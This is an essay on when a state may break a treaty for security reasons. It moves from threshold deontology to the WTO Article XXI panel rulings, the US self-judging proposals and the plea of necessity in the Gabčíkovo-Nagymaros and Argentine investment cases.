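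Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, proposes to locate thresholds by a democratic appeal to people's commonsense moral intuitions. Cook discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's suggestion that one might kill an innocent person to prevent something like fifty deaths. Ellis would say that if everybody agreed on fifty but nobody could explain why, the agreement would settle nothing. In national security, it also matters whose intuitions count, because citizens of the threatened state would probably accept a lower threshold than citizens of the state that would lose from the breach.

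In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a reply to Alexander, Michael Moore denies that thresholds are foreign to deontology. On his account, the most stringent obligation always wins. Below the threshold that is the duty not to kill or torture, and above it the duty to prevent the disaster. Because one principle explains both results, this is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are ad hoc. But as Moore recognises, it doesn't locate the threshold, because that would require a measure of stringency that doesn't already assume the answer.

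Ellis only sketches his own solution, which is to think of morality as working like law. A law's purpose fixes a range of sensible cut-offs, and legislators pick a point within that range. Nobody minds that the exact point is arbitrary. For example, a speed limit of 50 is no more rational than one of 48, but both are more rational than one of 150.

This model suits treaties better than it suits private morality. The parties can state their agreement's purpose and write down a threshold that serves it. Their agreement can also settle where the threshold lies, which Ellis thinks agreement cannot do in ethics, because the duty itself exists only because they agreed to it. The arbitrariness objection is therefore weak against a threshold that states have negotiated in advance, so long as what they agreed is not itself immoral. It is much stronger when a treaty contains no threshold and a government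 chooses one after the danger has appeared.

### A sliding scale

The threshold can be higher for graver wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a sliding threshold, as distinct from a fixed one. For example, it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Cook thinks most moderate deontologists would agree with this, and suggests that it might be permissible to lie, but not to murder, to save a few people.

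Walzer used the phrase "sliding scale" for a different argument, which he rejected, that the side with the juster cause has more rights in war. Winston Churchill made a version of this argument in the first winter of the Second World War, when he wanted to lay mines in neutral Norway's waters to stop Germany shipping iron ore through them. He argued that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small nations, so small nations should not tie its hands. Walzer replied that the justice of Britain's cause could not reduce the rights of Norwegians, who had done nothing to lose them. The threshold on Churchill's scale depends on how just the cause is, whereas on the scale Cook accepts it depends on what the breach does to its victims. Most governments think their own cause is just, so most would grant themselves a low threshold on Churchill's scale.

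A sliding scale partly answers the arbitrariness objection, because it gives a reason for treating different duties differently. It ranks thresholds, but someone still has to decide how much harm would justify a breach of a given gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the sliding version can perhaps be shown to recommend exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongs. If some amount of benefit can justify any breach, a government only has to check whether the benefit exceeds that amount, which is the same as the weighing view of commitments. To stay distinct from that view, the threshold version needs a floor, a level of harm below which no loss can justify a breach, however likely the loss is.

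### Likelihood

The threshold has to account for probability as well as severity, because most threats are uncertain. Suppose a government puts the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of losing a border province at 10. It faces a 1% chance of losing its independence, an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and a 60% chance of losing the province, an expected harm of 0.60 × 10 = 6. If the chance of losing its independence were 30%, the expected harm would be 30. The table applies three possible thresholds to these threats.

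| Threat | Harm | Expected harm | Harm of 50 or more | Expected harm of 5 or more | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing independence | 100 | 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 60% chance of losing a province | 10 | 6 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 30% chance of losing independence | 100 | 30 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The severity threshold ignores likelihood. A one-in-a-million chance of losing independence meets it just as a 30% chance does. Nearly every state can describe some course of events that ends in its own ruin, so a state could invoke the threshold at almost any time. The threshold is also strict in the case of the province, whose loss would not count even if it were certain.

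The threshold on expected harm has the opposite fault. It ranks losing the province above losing independence. It also brings back the weighing view, because it would let a state break its word to avoid a mild recession that was certain and had a harm of 5.

Requiring both tests avoids these mistakes, but a far-fetched scenario can still pass both if its harm is large enough. A catastrophe with a harm of one million and a probability of one in 100,000 has an expected harm of 10, and few people would want treaties to depend on guesses about such numbers. Thomas Jefferson insisted that a possible danger is never enough, which amounts to adding a minimum probability. But if the minimum is 10%, five independent threats of 9% each all fall below it, although the chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. A government should therefore judge the total danger to its independence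 rather than each threat separately.

None of these tests measures what the breach would achieve. If breaking the treaty lowers the chance of losing independence from 30% to 29%, it prevents an expected harm of 1, not 30. If breaking it provokes the partner and raises the chance to 32%, the breach makes things worse. So Primoratz's demand for strong evidence that the act will work matters as much as the height of the threshold. Governments tend to argue about the size of the threat, which is often easier to show than that the breach would help.

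### From killing civilians to breaking a treaty

Walzer, Shue and Primoratz set their thresholds so high because the act they might permit, killing civilians, is so terrible. Breaking a treaty is usually a much lesser wrong. Suspending a tariff concession kills nobody, the partner government can protest and retaliate, and the state can later restore the concession and pay for the damage. On a sliding scale, the threshold for such a breach should be well below extermination, and a serious threat to a state's independence would easily meet it. So even if Primoratz and Shue are right that preventing the loss of independence does not justify killing civilians, a state may still break a trade agreement to prevent that loss.

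The other conditions do not relax in the same way. Whether the breach will help and whether a less harmful measure would work are questions of fact, and even a small wrong is pointless if it achieves nothing. Imminence matters partly because a state whose danger is years away usually has time to consult its partners, renegotiate or give notice, so it can seldom claim that breaking its commitment is the only way to protect itself.

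The argument for a lower threshold fails for treaties that protect people from catastrophe. If a state breaks an agreement that keeps famine relief moving or a deadly pathogen contained, there may be many victims, and they may live in countries that had no part in the dispute. Such a breach is much closer to killing innocent people than to breaking a tariff promise, so only a comparably grave threat should justify it.

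When Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914, it broke a treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted to the German parliament that the invasion was a wrong, promised to make it good after the war, and pleaded that "necessity knows no law". Walzer rejected the plea for two reasons. Germany could have defended its territory without invading Belgium, which was only the quickest way to strike at France, and if defeated it would have lost Alsace-Lorraine and some colonies but survived as a nation. He thought Britain had a stronger case for mining Norwegian waters in April 1940, because defeating Nazism was morally necessary. But British leaders did not yet think they were in danger of losing the war and were hoping for a quick victory. Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the Norwegians, who had tried to stay out of the war, spent the rest of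 it under occupation.

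## What do security exceptions written into treaties permit?

The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT is a threshold that states negotiated in advance. Drafted in 1947, it is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. It applies to every promise in the GATT, including promises to keep tariffs within agreed limits, not to discriminate between trading partners and to let goods cross a member's territory.

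No tribunal interpreted the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) until 2019. Since then, WTO panels, the three-person tribunals that hear trade disputes, have issued seven reports on it or on the matching exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. In all seven, the panel decided for itself whether the exception applied. The United States has long maintained that panels have no authority to do this.

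### The words of Article XXI(b)

The central paragraph lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action also fits one of three descriptions. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints the text with long extracts from the first two panel reports.

"Which it considers" leaves at least part of the judgement to the member taking the action. A tribunal deciding whether a measure was "necessary" would normally ask whether something less harmful to trade would have worked, but here the member's own view counts. "Essential security interests" is narrower than "security interests". The first panel took it to mean interests related to a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home.

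The three descriptions are:

1. action relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or to their sources;
2. action relating to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
3. action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The first two exceptions cover particular kinds of goods and do not require a crisis, so a member may restrict uranium exports in peacetime. The third covers any goods, but only during a crisis. All seven reports focus on the third, although a government defending export controls on advanced chips could also try to invoke the second, since armies use chips.

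The GATT's security exception sets no minimum likelihood for the danger and does not exclude dangers that the member itself created. It also does not require compensation or notice. The matching clause in the WTO's services agreement does require members to tell a WTO council, as fully as possible, when they take security measures and when they end them.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

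Governments disagree about how much the phrase "which it considers" leaves to a member's own judgment. It might cover only whether the action is necessary, or also which of the member's interests are essential, or even whether the action fits one of the three descriptions. On the last view, the clause is entirely self-judging, and the WTO must accept a member's claim that an emergency exists.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice interpreted a security exception that lacked the words "it considers". The clause, in a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries, allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this wording with the GATT's and held that the United States was not the only judge of what was necessary. It ruled that laying mines in Nicaragua's ports could not possibly qualify. It also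 could not find that the American trade embargo of May 1985 was necessary, because the United States had criticised Nicaragua's policies for four years and the Court saw no evidence that they had become a threat to essential interests just then. Tribunals hearing investors' claims over Argentina's financial crisis later held that a similar clause did not make the state the only judge either. The words "it considers" therefore make a difference, but the Court was not interpreting the GATT and did not have to decide how much.

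The American case for the widest reading rests partly on grammar. In *US – Origin Marking*, a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out that neither "or" nor "and" joins the three subparagraphs, and argued that each must therefore be read with the opening words. It took the first two as examples of essential security interests. In a steel dispute, USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* treated the third as a description of the action, which must be taken in time of war or emergency. This reading doesn't settle who decides, because the timing of the action could just as well be a condition for others to check.

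The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) accepted that the wording could be read to let a member decide for itself whether the three descriptions applied. It rejected that reading because the descriptions exist to limit the member's discretion, and they could not do so if the member made that decision. The panel added that wars, arms shipments and dates are facts that an outsider can establish. It also thought that letting each member's duties depend on its own will would conflict with the treaty's aim of making trade secure and predictable.

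The drafting history supports the same reading. In 1947, the American officials who wrote the clause disagreed about whether any of it should be open to review. The side that won the vote wanted countries to have discretion only over whether their actions were necessary. One of them thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to offer a legal escape on the mere pretext of security. When the Dutch delegate asked what the clause meant, an American delegate answered that an exception for anything relating to security "would permit anything under the sun". The same delegate said that a country at war must be able to determine its own security interests, which supports some self-judging, but not unlimited self-judging.

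When WTO members adopted the 2019 report, the United States replied that it had held its view for over seventy years, and that every member whose security measures had previously drawn a complaint had shared it, including the European Union and Canada. The panel had surveyed statements from those decades and found no common understanding. By 2019 the European Union and Canada welcomed the panel's interpretation.

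The 2018 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, without limiting them to listed circumstances. Governments that want a fully self-judging clause evidently know how to write one. A treaty among three countries cannot prove what many more agreed in 1947, but together with the drafting history it makes the panels' reading the more convincing one.

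### The test in Russia – Traffic in Transit

From 2014 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods travelling across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. By 2016 lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus and pass Russian checkpoints with special seals and registration cards, and Russia had banned some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to go further. It did not contest the alleged breaches in detail.

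The panel disagreed and worked out a test, which the next panel restated as four steps:

1. There must be a war or other emergency in international relations, as an objective fact.
2. The member must have acted during it.
3. The member must state its essential security interests clearly enough for a panel to see whether the action has any link with them.
4. The action must not be so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that nobody could plausibly believe the member took it to protect those interests.

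The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes do not count unless they raise military or public-order concerns. Relations between Russia and Ukraine easily met this definition. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. All the restrictions dated from 2014 or later, so they were imposed during the emergency.

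The third and fourth steps rest on the duty to apply treaties in good faith. The panel's example of bad faith was a member that relabels an ordinary trade interest as an essential security interest. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the member's explanation must be. Russia offered very little explanation. It put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest across a border, refugees and sanctions, and when the panel asked how closely this matched reality, it referred to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own reports. Because there was a war in a neighbouring country, the panel found even this "minimally satisfactory". It rejected Russia's argument about jurisdiction but ruled in Russia's favour, because it found a plausible connection between the restrictions and border security and left the judgment of their necessity to Russia.

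The United States objected that the panel had made Russia's case for it. The objection has some merit, since Russia had the burden of proof and had declined to meet it. But the war was public knowledge, and it would have been artificial for the panel to ignore it.

A more serious weakness is that the panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. Under its reading of Article XXI, a state can create an emergency and then use it to set aside its treaty obligations. Russia could therefore rely on the crisis that followed its occupation of Crimea, even though the General Assembly had condemned the occupation.

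### Saudi Arabia and the pirated broadcasts

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. That August beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster operating in Saudi Arabia, began showing programmes that belonged to beIN, a sports company based in Qatar. Saudi measures prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ. The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) found that both the measures and the failure to prosecute breached the WTO's intellectual property agreement, whose security clause has the same wording as Article XXI(b)(iii).

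Saudi Arabia called the break in relations "the ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Qatar answered that a state cannot create an emergency by cutting ties and then cite that emergency to justify cutting them, and Japan called the Saudi argument circular. The panel agreed with Saudi Arabia that the break could be seen this way, but it also relied on similar action by other states and on the gravity of the accusations, without deciding whether the accusations were true. At the third step, the panel found protection from "terrorism and extremism" specific enough because it thought this requirement "not a particularly onerous one".

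The panel accepted only one of the two measures at the last step. Keeping Saudi lawyers away from beIN passed because it fitted a general policy of ending contact between Saudis and Qataris. Prosecuting beoutQ would have required no contact with any Qatari. European football's governing body, UEFA, and other foreign rights holders had already sent evidence of the piracy, which was hurting them as well. The panel found no connection between tolerating the piracy and protecting Saudi Arabia from terrorism. The failure to prosecute is the only measure so far to be rejected as implausible, which suggests that this step rules out only measures with no visible link to the crisis.

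### Steel, aluminium and Hong Kong labels

The first Trump administration put extra duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, under an American law that allows import restrictions for national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained to the WTO. In its December 2022 report on China's complaint, the panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations. Third World Network reports that the panels in the other three cases reached the same result.

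The United States named a worldwide glut of steel as its emergency, according to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (2022), which asks what would have happened if it had named a different one. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a commentary published on the day the Russian ruling came out, had suggested an answer. It argues that any of the military operations in which the United States was then engaged would count as an emergency, but that it would be very hard to connect steel tariffs with them. If this is right, a government could pass the first step by choosing its emergency well, and the loose plausibility test would be the main limit on its use of the exception.

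*US – Origin Marking*, also from December 2022, arose from China's tightening control over Hong Kong. In July 2020 President Trump declared Hong Kong no longer autonomous enough for separate treatment, and from that November its goods had to carry labels naming China as their origin. The United States argued that the erosion of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong was an emergency in international relations.

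The panel set a stricter standard than the one from 2019. It compared the English text with the French and Spanish ones, which refer to "grave" international tension, and concluded that an emergency must be of the utmost gravity, "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations. According to the WTO report, the panel imagined a scale from friendly relations to complete breakdown. Most political tensions, even serious ones, are too far from breakdown to qualify. The panel was more lenient in another respect, as it did not require that an emergency always involve military or public-order interests.

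The WTO panel then looked for signs of a breakdown in relations and found mostly continued cooperation. The United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services. Hong Kong still took part separately from China in 24 international bodies, including the WTO. The sanctions Congress had passed over Hong Kong in 2020 excluded restrictions on imported goods. Other governments had suspended extradition treaties and eased immigration for Hong Kong residents, and the panel accepted that they were seriously concerned, but it had no evidence on record of measures against China itself. The panel concluded that the United States had not demonstrated an emergency. The European Union, which strongly supports review by panels, had seen significant signs of one, so an objective test doesn't guarantee agreement.

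*If I Were an Appellate Body* (2023) criticises this standard for tying the exception to the moment when relations break down without defining how long the emergency then lasts. Relations can stay broken for decades, and it is unclear whether the exception would remain available throughout.

The standard also gives governments that want to rely on the exception an awkward incentive to do more damage. Saudi Arabia cut every tie with Qatar, and the panel treated this as evidence of an emergency. The United States restricted only a few areas of its relations with Hong Kong, and this restraint counted against it.

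### Rulings that never take effect

A panel report binds the parties only after WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, whose seven seats are all empty because the United States has blocked new appointments for years. In February 2026 the United States rejected, for the ninety-fifth time, a proposal backed by 130 countries to fill the seats. A losing party can therefore stop a report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". Naidu (2026) of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, counts more than thirty such appeals in *Into the Void* and notes that developing countries made over half of them.

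WTO members have adopted only one of the seven reports on security exceptions, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, in which the state invoking security won. No state has yet come under a binding duty to withdraw a measure because its Article XXI defence failed. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* records that the United States appealed the *Origin Marking* report and all four steel and aluminium reports. Saudi Arabia appealed the remaining one. It later restored relations with Qatar, and in April 2022 Qatar told the WTO that the two had settled and that it would not seek adoption.

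If a report is not adopted, the complaining state cannot get the usual remedy of WTO permission to retaliate when the other side does not comply. Later panels can still draw on the report, as the *Origin Marking* panel did with the unadopted Saudi report, and governments cite such reports in negotiations and later disputes. Some members have agreed to take appeals to arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

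### The Inflation Reduction Act report

In the most recent American defeat, on 30 January 2026, a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidises clean energy. The panel made no finding on Article XXI, the security exception.

The confusion arises because the United States did invoke the article for one part of the law, which denied buyers a tax credit for electric cars if a "foreign entity of concern" had supplied certain materials or parts. In its first submission, USTR argued that Article XXI(b) covered this exclusion and that a panel could only note that the United States had invoked it. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) repeated that the exclusion was a matter of national security. But Congress had by then ended the car credit, and China withdrew its claims about it on 3 October 2025.

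Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* examines a WTO panel's reasoning on bonus credits for renewable energy projects that use American steel, iron and components. The United States admitted that the credits broke WTO rules. Its defence relied entirely on Article XX(a), which allows measures necessary to protect public morals, rather than on a security exception. It said that the credits protected Americans from immoral Chinese conduct such as forced labour and theft. The panel accepted that forced labour and theft raise moral concerns, but found that Congress had not designed the credits to address them. Officials had explained the law in terms of industry, supply chains and security, which the panel held were not moral concerns. Projects that used Chinese steel could also still collect the basic credit.

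The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus credits by 1 October 2026. On 23 February the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case because it has no members.

The report may still affect how governments use Article XXI. In *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, Galbraith and Wu (2026) expect that states may turn to the security exception next, because panels defer more to the invoking state there than under the public morals exception. Panels do leave the member to judge necessity, but they defer less on whether an emergency exists, which a supporter of industrial subsidies would still have to demonstrate.

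### The American proposals

The United States wants WTO members to settle the dispute over whether the security exceptions are self-judging by adopting an official interpretation. Under its proposal of March 2026, each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* reproduces the text, in which the United States argues that litigation over security is futile because no government will give up a measure it considers essential. Its own conduct so far supports this claim, but the United States is not a neutral source on whether such litigation is useful, because it promises in advance to ignore the rulings.

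The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, which also suggested that a state harmed by a security measure should bring a non-violation claim. In such a claim, a member complains that another member's measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect from the treaty, even if the measure broke no rule. The winner cannot demand that the measure end, but it can ask for an adjustment that restores the balance, such as lower tariffs on other goods.

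If a state had to compensate the countries it harmed by invoking a security exception, no panel would have to judge whether its fears were justified. Suppose a grain exporter invokes security to favour its own millers, who gain 60 million dollars while its neighbours lose 100 million. If the exporter had to offer the neighbours concessions worth 100 million, the false claim would no longer be profitable. If the danger were real, the exporter could still act at once and provide the concessions.

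The scheme would work only if someone could set the amount and make the exporter pay it. A panel ruling on a non-violation claim, like any other panel ruling, could be blocked by an appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it. It is also unclear whether the offer still stands. The security section of the March 2026 paper does not mention rebalancing, and the commentary that reproduces it asks whether the Trump administration still supports the idea.

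Naidu, writing in a personal capacity, argues that the March proposal would create a "zone of immunity" for any measure that a member describes in security terms. Every member could formally claim this immunity, but in her view only powerful ones could use it for industrial policy, because weaker states lack the geopolitical weight to sustain such claims. She also considers the proposal's adoption a practical possibility, since an official interpretation needs the votes of three quarters of the members, not all of them.

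Her point about power is persuasive, although power already matters under the present rules. A small country that wins permission to retaliate against a large one can rarely do enough economic harm to change the large country's policy. The proposal would remove the ruling, which is often the only thing a small country gets. The vote seems unlikely to happen soon, since many governments have told panels that they favour review.

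### What each reading permits

The readings differ most over tense situations short of war. The table shows only whether the grain exporter's situation would count as an emergency under each reading. The panels' readings would also require the exporter to state its interests and show a plausible link.

| Situation | Fully self-judging | "Heightened tension" (2019) | "Breakdown or near-breakdown" (2022) |
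|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict with a neighbour | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Several neighbours cut all ties, alleging support for terrorism | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A neighbour masses troops, but trade and diplomacy continue | Passes | Passes | Uncertain |
| A world grain glut ruins farmers | Passes | Fails | Fails |

On the fully self-judging reading, the threshold is whatever the invoking government sincerely considers essential. Since nobody checks its sincerity, a government could protect its farmers from a grain glut and call the measure security. Such abuse is not inevitable, since the 2019 panel found that most past uses of the third description concerned armed conflict or acute international crises, even though no tribunal had ruled on it. But members showed this restraint when few governments considered steel or solar panels security matters, and it may not last now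 that many do.

The 2019 reading requires a real crisis with a military or public-order side, but once one exists, a member can add restrictions that mainly serve its own industries. The restrictions need only a plausible link to the crisis, and nobody reviews whether they are necessary. A member can also gain from prolonging a crisis or starting one.

Under the 2022 reading, an emergency exists only when relations between states have collapsed or nearly collapsed. This blocks most attempts to relabel ordinary trade measures as security measures, but it also gives states a reason to escalate. It offers little to a state facing a slow or hidden danger from a country with which it still trades normally. Such a state may try to stretch the wording on arms and military supplies, which requires no emergency, or it may break the rules and appeal any ruling against it.

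## When does necessity excuse a breach?

A state can still plead necessity when no treaty exception covers its measure. The conditions are strict mainly because the plea can succeed even against a partner that has done nothing wrong.

The conditions appear in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints them with the Commission's commentary and extracts from the decisions that have applied them. Under Article 25, a state may not invoke necessity unless its act:

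1. is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril; and
2. does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

Even then, the plea fails if the obligation excludes it or if the state contributed to the situation. A state must meet all of these conditions, so one with an overwhelming case on one condition can still lose on another.

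### The conditions one by one

The essential interest is usually the easiest condition to meet. It can belong to the state, its people or the whole international community, and it need not concern the state's survival. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. The British government gave no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said that everything else had failed.

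The "only way" requirement is much harder to satisfy. The plea fails if the state had any other lawful means, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The Commission counts cooperation with other states or through international organisations among those means. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas to protect halibut from overfishing. Spain objected that the seizure violated the regional fisheries treaty, to which Canada was a party, while Canada maintained that the regional organisation's measures had not worked. On the Commission's reading, a plea of necessity would have depended largely on whether Canada was right about that. The International Court of Justice never decided the point because it found that it had no jurisdiction.

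Even when the danger is real, the test also applies to the particular measure a government chooses. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court was not convinced that a wall along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel's interests.

Under the condition about other states' interests, the Commission holds that the interest at risk must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment, not just from the acting state's point of view. If a grain exporter stops its sales to prevent hunger at home and causes famine in a neighboring country, the plea should fail even though the exporter's own shortage is real. A state pleading necessity therefore can't give its interests extra weight because they are its own, whereas the stronger forms of national-interest primacy would let it do so.

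A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes the plea, expressly or by implication, as the laws of war generally do. Necessity also never excuses the breach of a peremptory norm. A state that helped cause the emergency loses the plea only if its contribution was substantial, not "merely incidental or peripheral". The panel in the Russian transit case read the GATT's security exception as having no such bar, so a government that provokes an emergency may be able to use the exception but not the customary defence of necessity.

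### Hungary and the Danube dams

The fullest judicial treatment of the defence is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, and to share the costs and the electricity equally. The larger power station would be at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and the smaller at Nagymaros in Hungary. By Hungary's account, Gabčíkovo would store water in a 60-square-kilometre reservoir at Dunakiliti and release it twice a day, when demand for power was highest, and Nagymaros would even out the surges downstream.

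By the spring of 1989 the dam at Dunakiliti was 90 per cent complete and the one at Gabčíkovo 85 per cent. But the project had attracted intense criticism in Hungary, and on 13 May the government suspended work at Nagymaros. It suspended work at Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros in October.

Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It predicted that groundwater would fall, the river's side channels would silt up and the floodplain's plants and animals would die out. It said erosion below Nagymaros would also threaten the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which took over the dispute after Czechoslovakia split in 1993, replied that Hungary was exaggerating and that the two countries could have remedied most of the problems.

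The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but it rejected the plea of necessity on three other grounds. It used a 1980 draft of Article 25, whose conditions were almost the same as the final version's.

The Court found that Hungary had not established a grave and imminent peril. In 1989 the Hungarian government spoke of "uncertainties" and kept asking for more studies. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences called the risk unacceptable but said nobody could be certain the harm would follow. The dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros depended on how the power stations would operate, and the two governments had not yet agreed on the final operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells seemed more pressing, but dredging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed there before 1980, so the project was not the only source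 of danger. Around Gabčíkovo, the feared damage would come mostly from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. Both sides had filed extensive scientific evidence, but the Court did not need to decide whose was better to reach its ruling.

Hungary also had alternatives. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below the Nagymaros dam to counter the erosion, and purified river water for Budapest. The Court held that the extra cost made no difference. The Dunakiliti dam was on Hungarian territory, so Hungary could have controlled at least part of the flow there. The two governments were still negotiating, and might have changed the project without abandoning it.

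Finally, Hungary had helped bring about the situation. It had asked to slow the work down in 1983, agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, and suspended it three months later. The Court acknowledged the political upheaval in Hungary that year but held that these decisions would have defeated the plea even if Hungary had proved everything else.

In May 1992 Hungary went further and declared the treaty terminated, with six days' notice. Czechoslovakia was by then building a substitute dam on its own territory, and in October it diverted most of the Danube into a canal feeding Gabčíkovo. The International Court of Justice ruled that necessity can never end a treaty. At most, the treaty is "dormant" while the necessity lasts, and the duty to perform it then resumes. The Court also rejected Hungary's separate claim that circumstances had fundamentally changed. It found that Czechoslovakia had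 also broken the treaty by diverting the river, but that the treaty remained in force despite both sides' breaches.

### How certain must a distant danger be?

Much of the security debate is about dangers that may be years away, so the Court's remarks on imminence matter beyond disputes over rivers. The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", which require far more than possibility. A distant peril can still count as imminent, but only if the state establishes that its distance makes it no less "certain and inevitable".

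The required certainty seems to depend on how near the danger is. If engineers prove that a dam will make a city's water undrinkable in thirty years, that peril could qualify, but a one-in-three chance of the same result in thirty years could not. A one-in-three chance of it next month is harder to classify. The Court said that the word "peril" evokes risk, which distinguishes it from damage that has already happened, so a nearby danger presumably doesn't have to be certain. But the Court gave no minimum probability, and the Commission says in its commentary only that some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

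On either wording, a remote chance of catastrophe fails, as it would have under Thomas Jefferson's test, however great the possible harm.

This approach is weak because proof may arrive too late. The Hungarian Academy's committee wanted at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished before anyone made a reliable forecast, so Hungary could have obtained that evidence only by completing the project it feared. The Court's list of alternatives partly solves this problem, because a government can build a dam, monitor the groundwater and adjust the flow. The 1977 treaty also required both sides to protect water quality and nature, and left room to revise the plans as knowledge improved. These measures work well when damage is slow and reversible, but poorly when it is sudden and permanent. Binder (2022), in *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, uses the judgment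 to examine what the traditional tools of general international law can and cannot do for the environment. The demand for near-certainty is one of their limits.

A state with thirty years' warning also has time to try other remedies. To plead necessity early, it would have to show that these will fail, or that they will no longer be available by the time the danger becomes obvious.

### Argentina's financial crisis

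In the 1990s Argentina sold its gas utilities to private investors and let them set tariffs in dollars, when the law fixed one peso at one dollar. The economy collapsed in 2001. Quimbee's *LG&E Energy Corporation, et al. v. Argentine Republic*, a summary for law students, records that the central bank lost 40 per cent of its reserves in one quarter and that unemployment reached 25 per cent. After the government restricted bank withdrawals, people looted and rioted. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the fixed exchange rate and converted the utilities' tariffs into pesos.

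American investors brought claims against Argentina under a 1991 investment treaty between the two countries. Argentina pleaded necessity under customary international law. It also relied on Article XI, under which the treaty does not preclude measures "necessary" for public order or for a party's "own essential security interests".

The investor CMS Gas Transmission won its case in May 2005 before a tribunal of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. The tribunal accepted that Article XI could cover an economic emergency, but said the crisis, though severe, fell short of "total economic and social collapse". It found that Argentina had other options and that government policies going back to the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis. It concluded that some elements of necessity were partly present, but not all of them. The tribunal ordered Argentina to pay 133.2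 million dollars.

In October 2006 another ICSID tribunal reached the opposite conclusion in a claim by the energy company LG&E. It excused Argentina from 1 December 2001 until 26 April 2003, and held it liable for breaches before and after. The judge Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals, and had also been on the bench in the Danube case. The two tribunals differed on nearly every point that mattered:

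| Issue | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious, but not a collapse | Enough to threaten essential interests, including economic ones |
| Other means | Argentina had other options | A broad recovery plan was the only means |
| Contribution | Substantial, over two decades | The investors had not proved it |
| Article XI | Tested by the customary conditions | Enough by itself, with custom as support |
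| Result | No excuse | An excuse for nearly 17 months |

Two of these differences explain most of the split. The CMS tribunal asked whether Argentina could have avoided these particular measures, while the LG&E tribunal asked whether Argentina needed some comprehensive response and treated the choice among possible plans as secondary. The CMS approach is closer to the Court's opinion on the wall, where the particular route mattered. But economists can always propose another policy in an economic crisis, so if a tribunal applies that approach literally, hardly any economic emergency could qualify.

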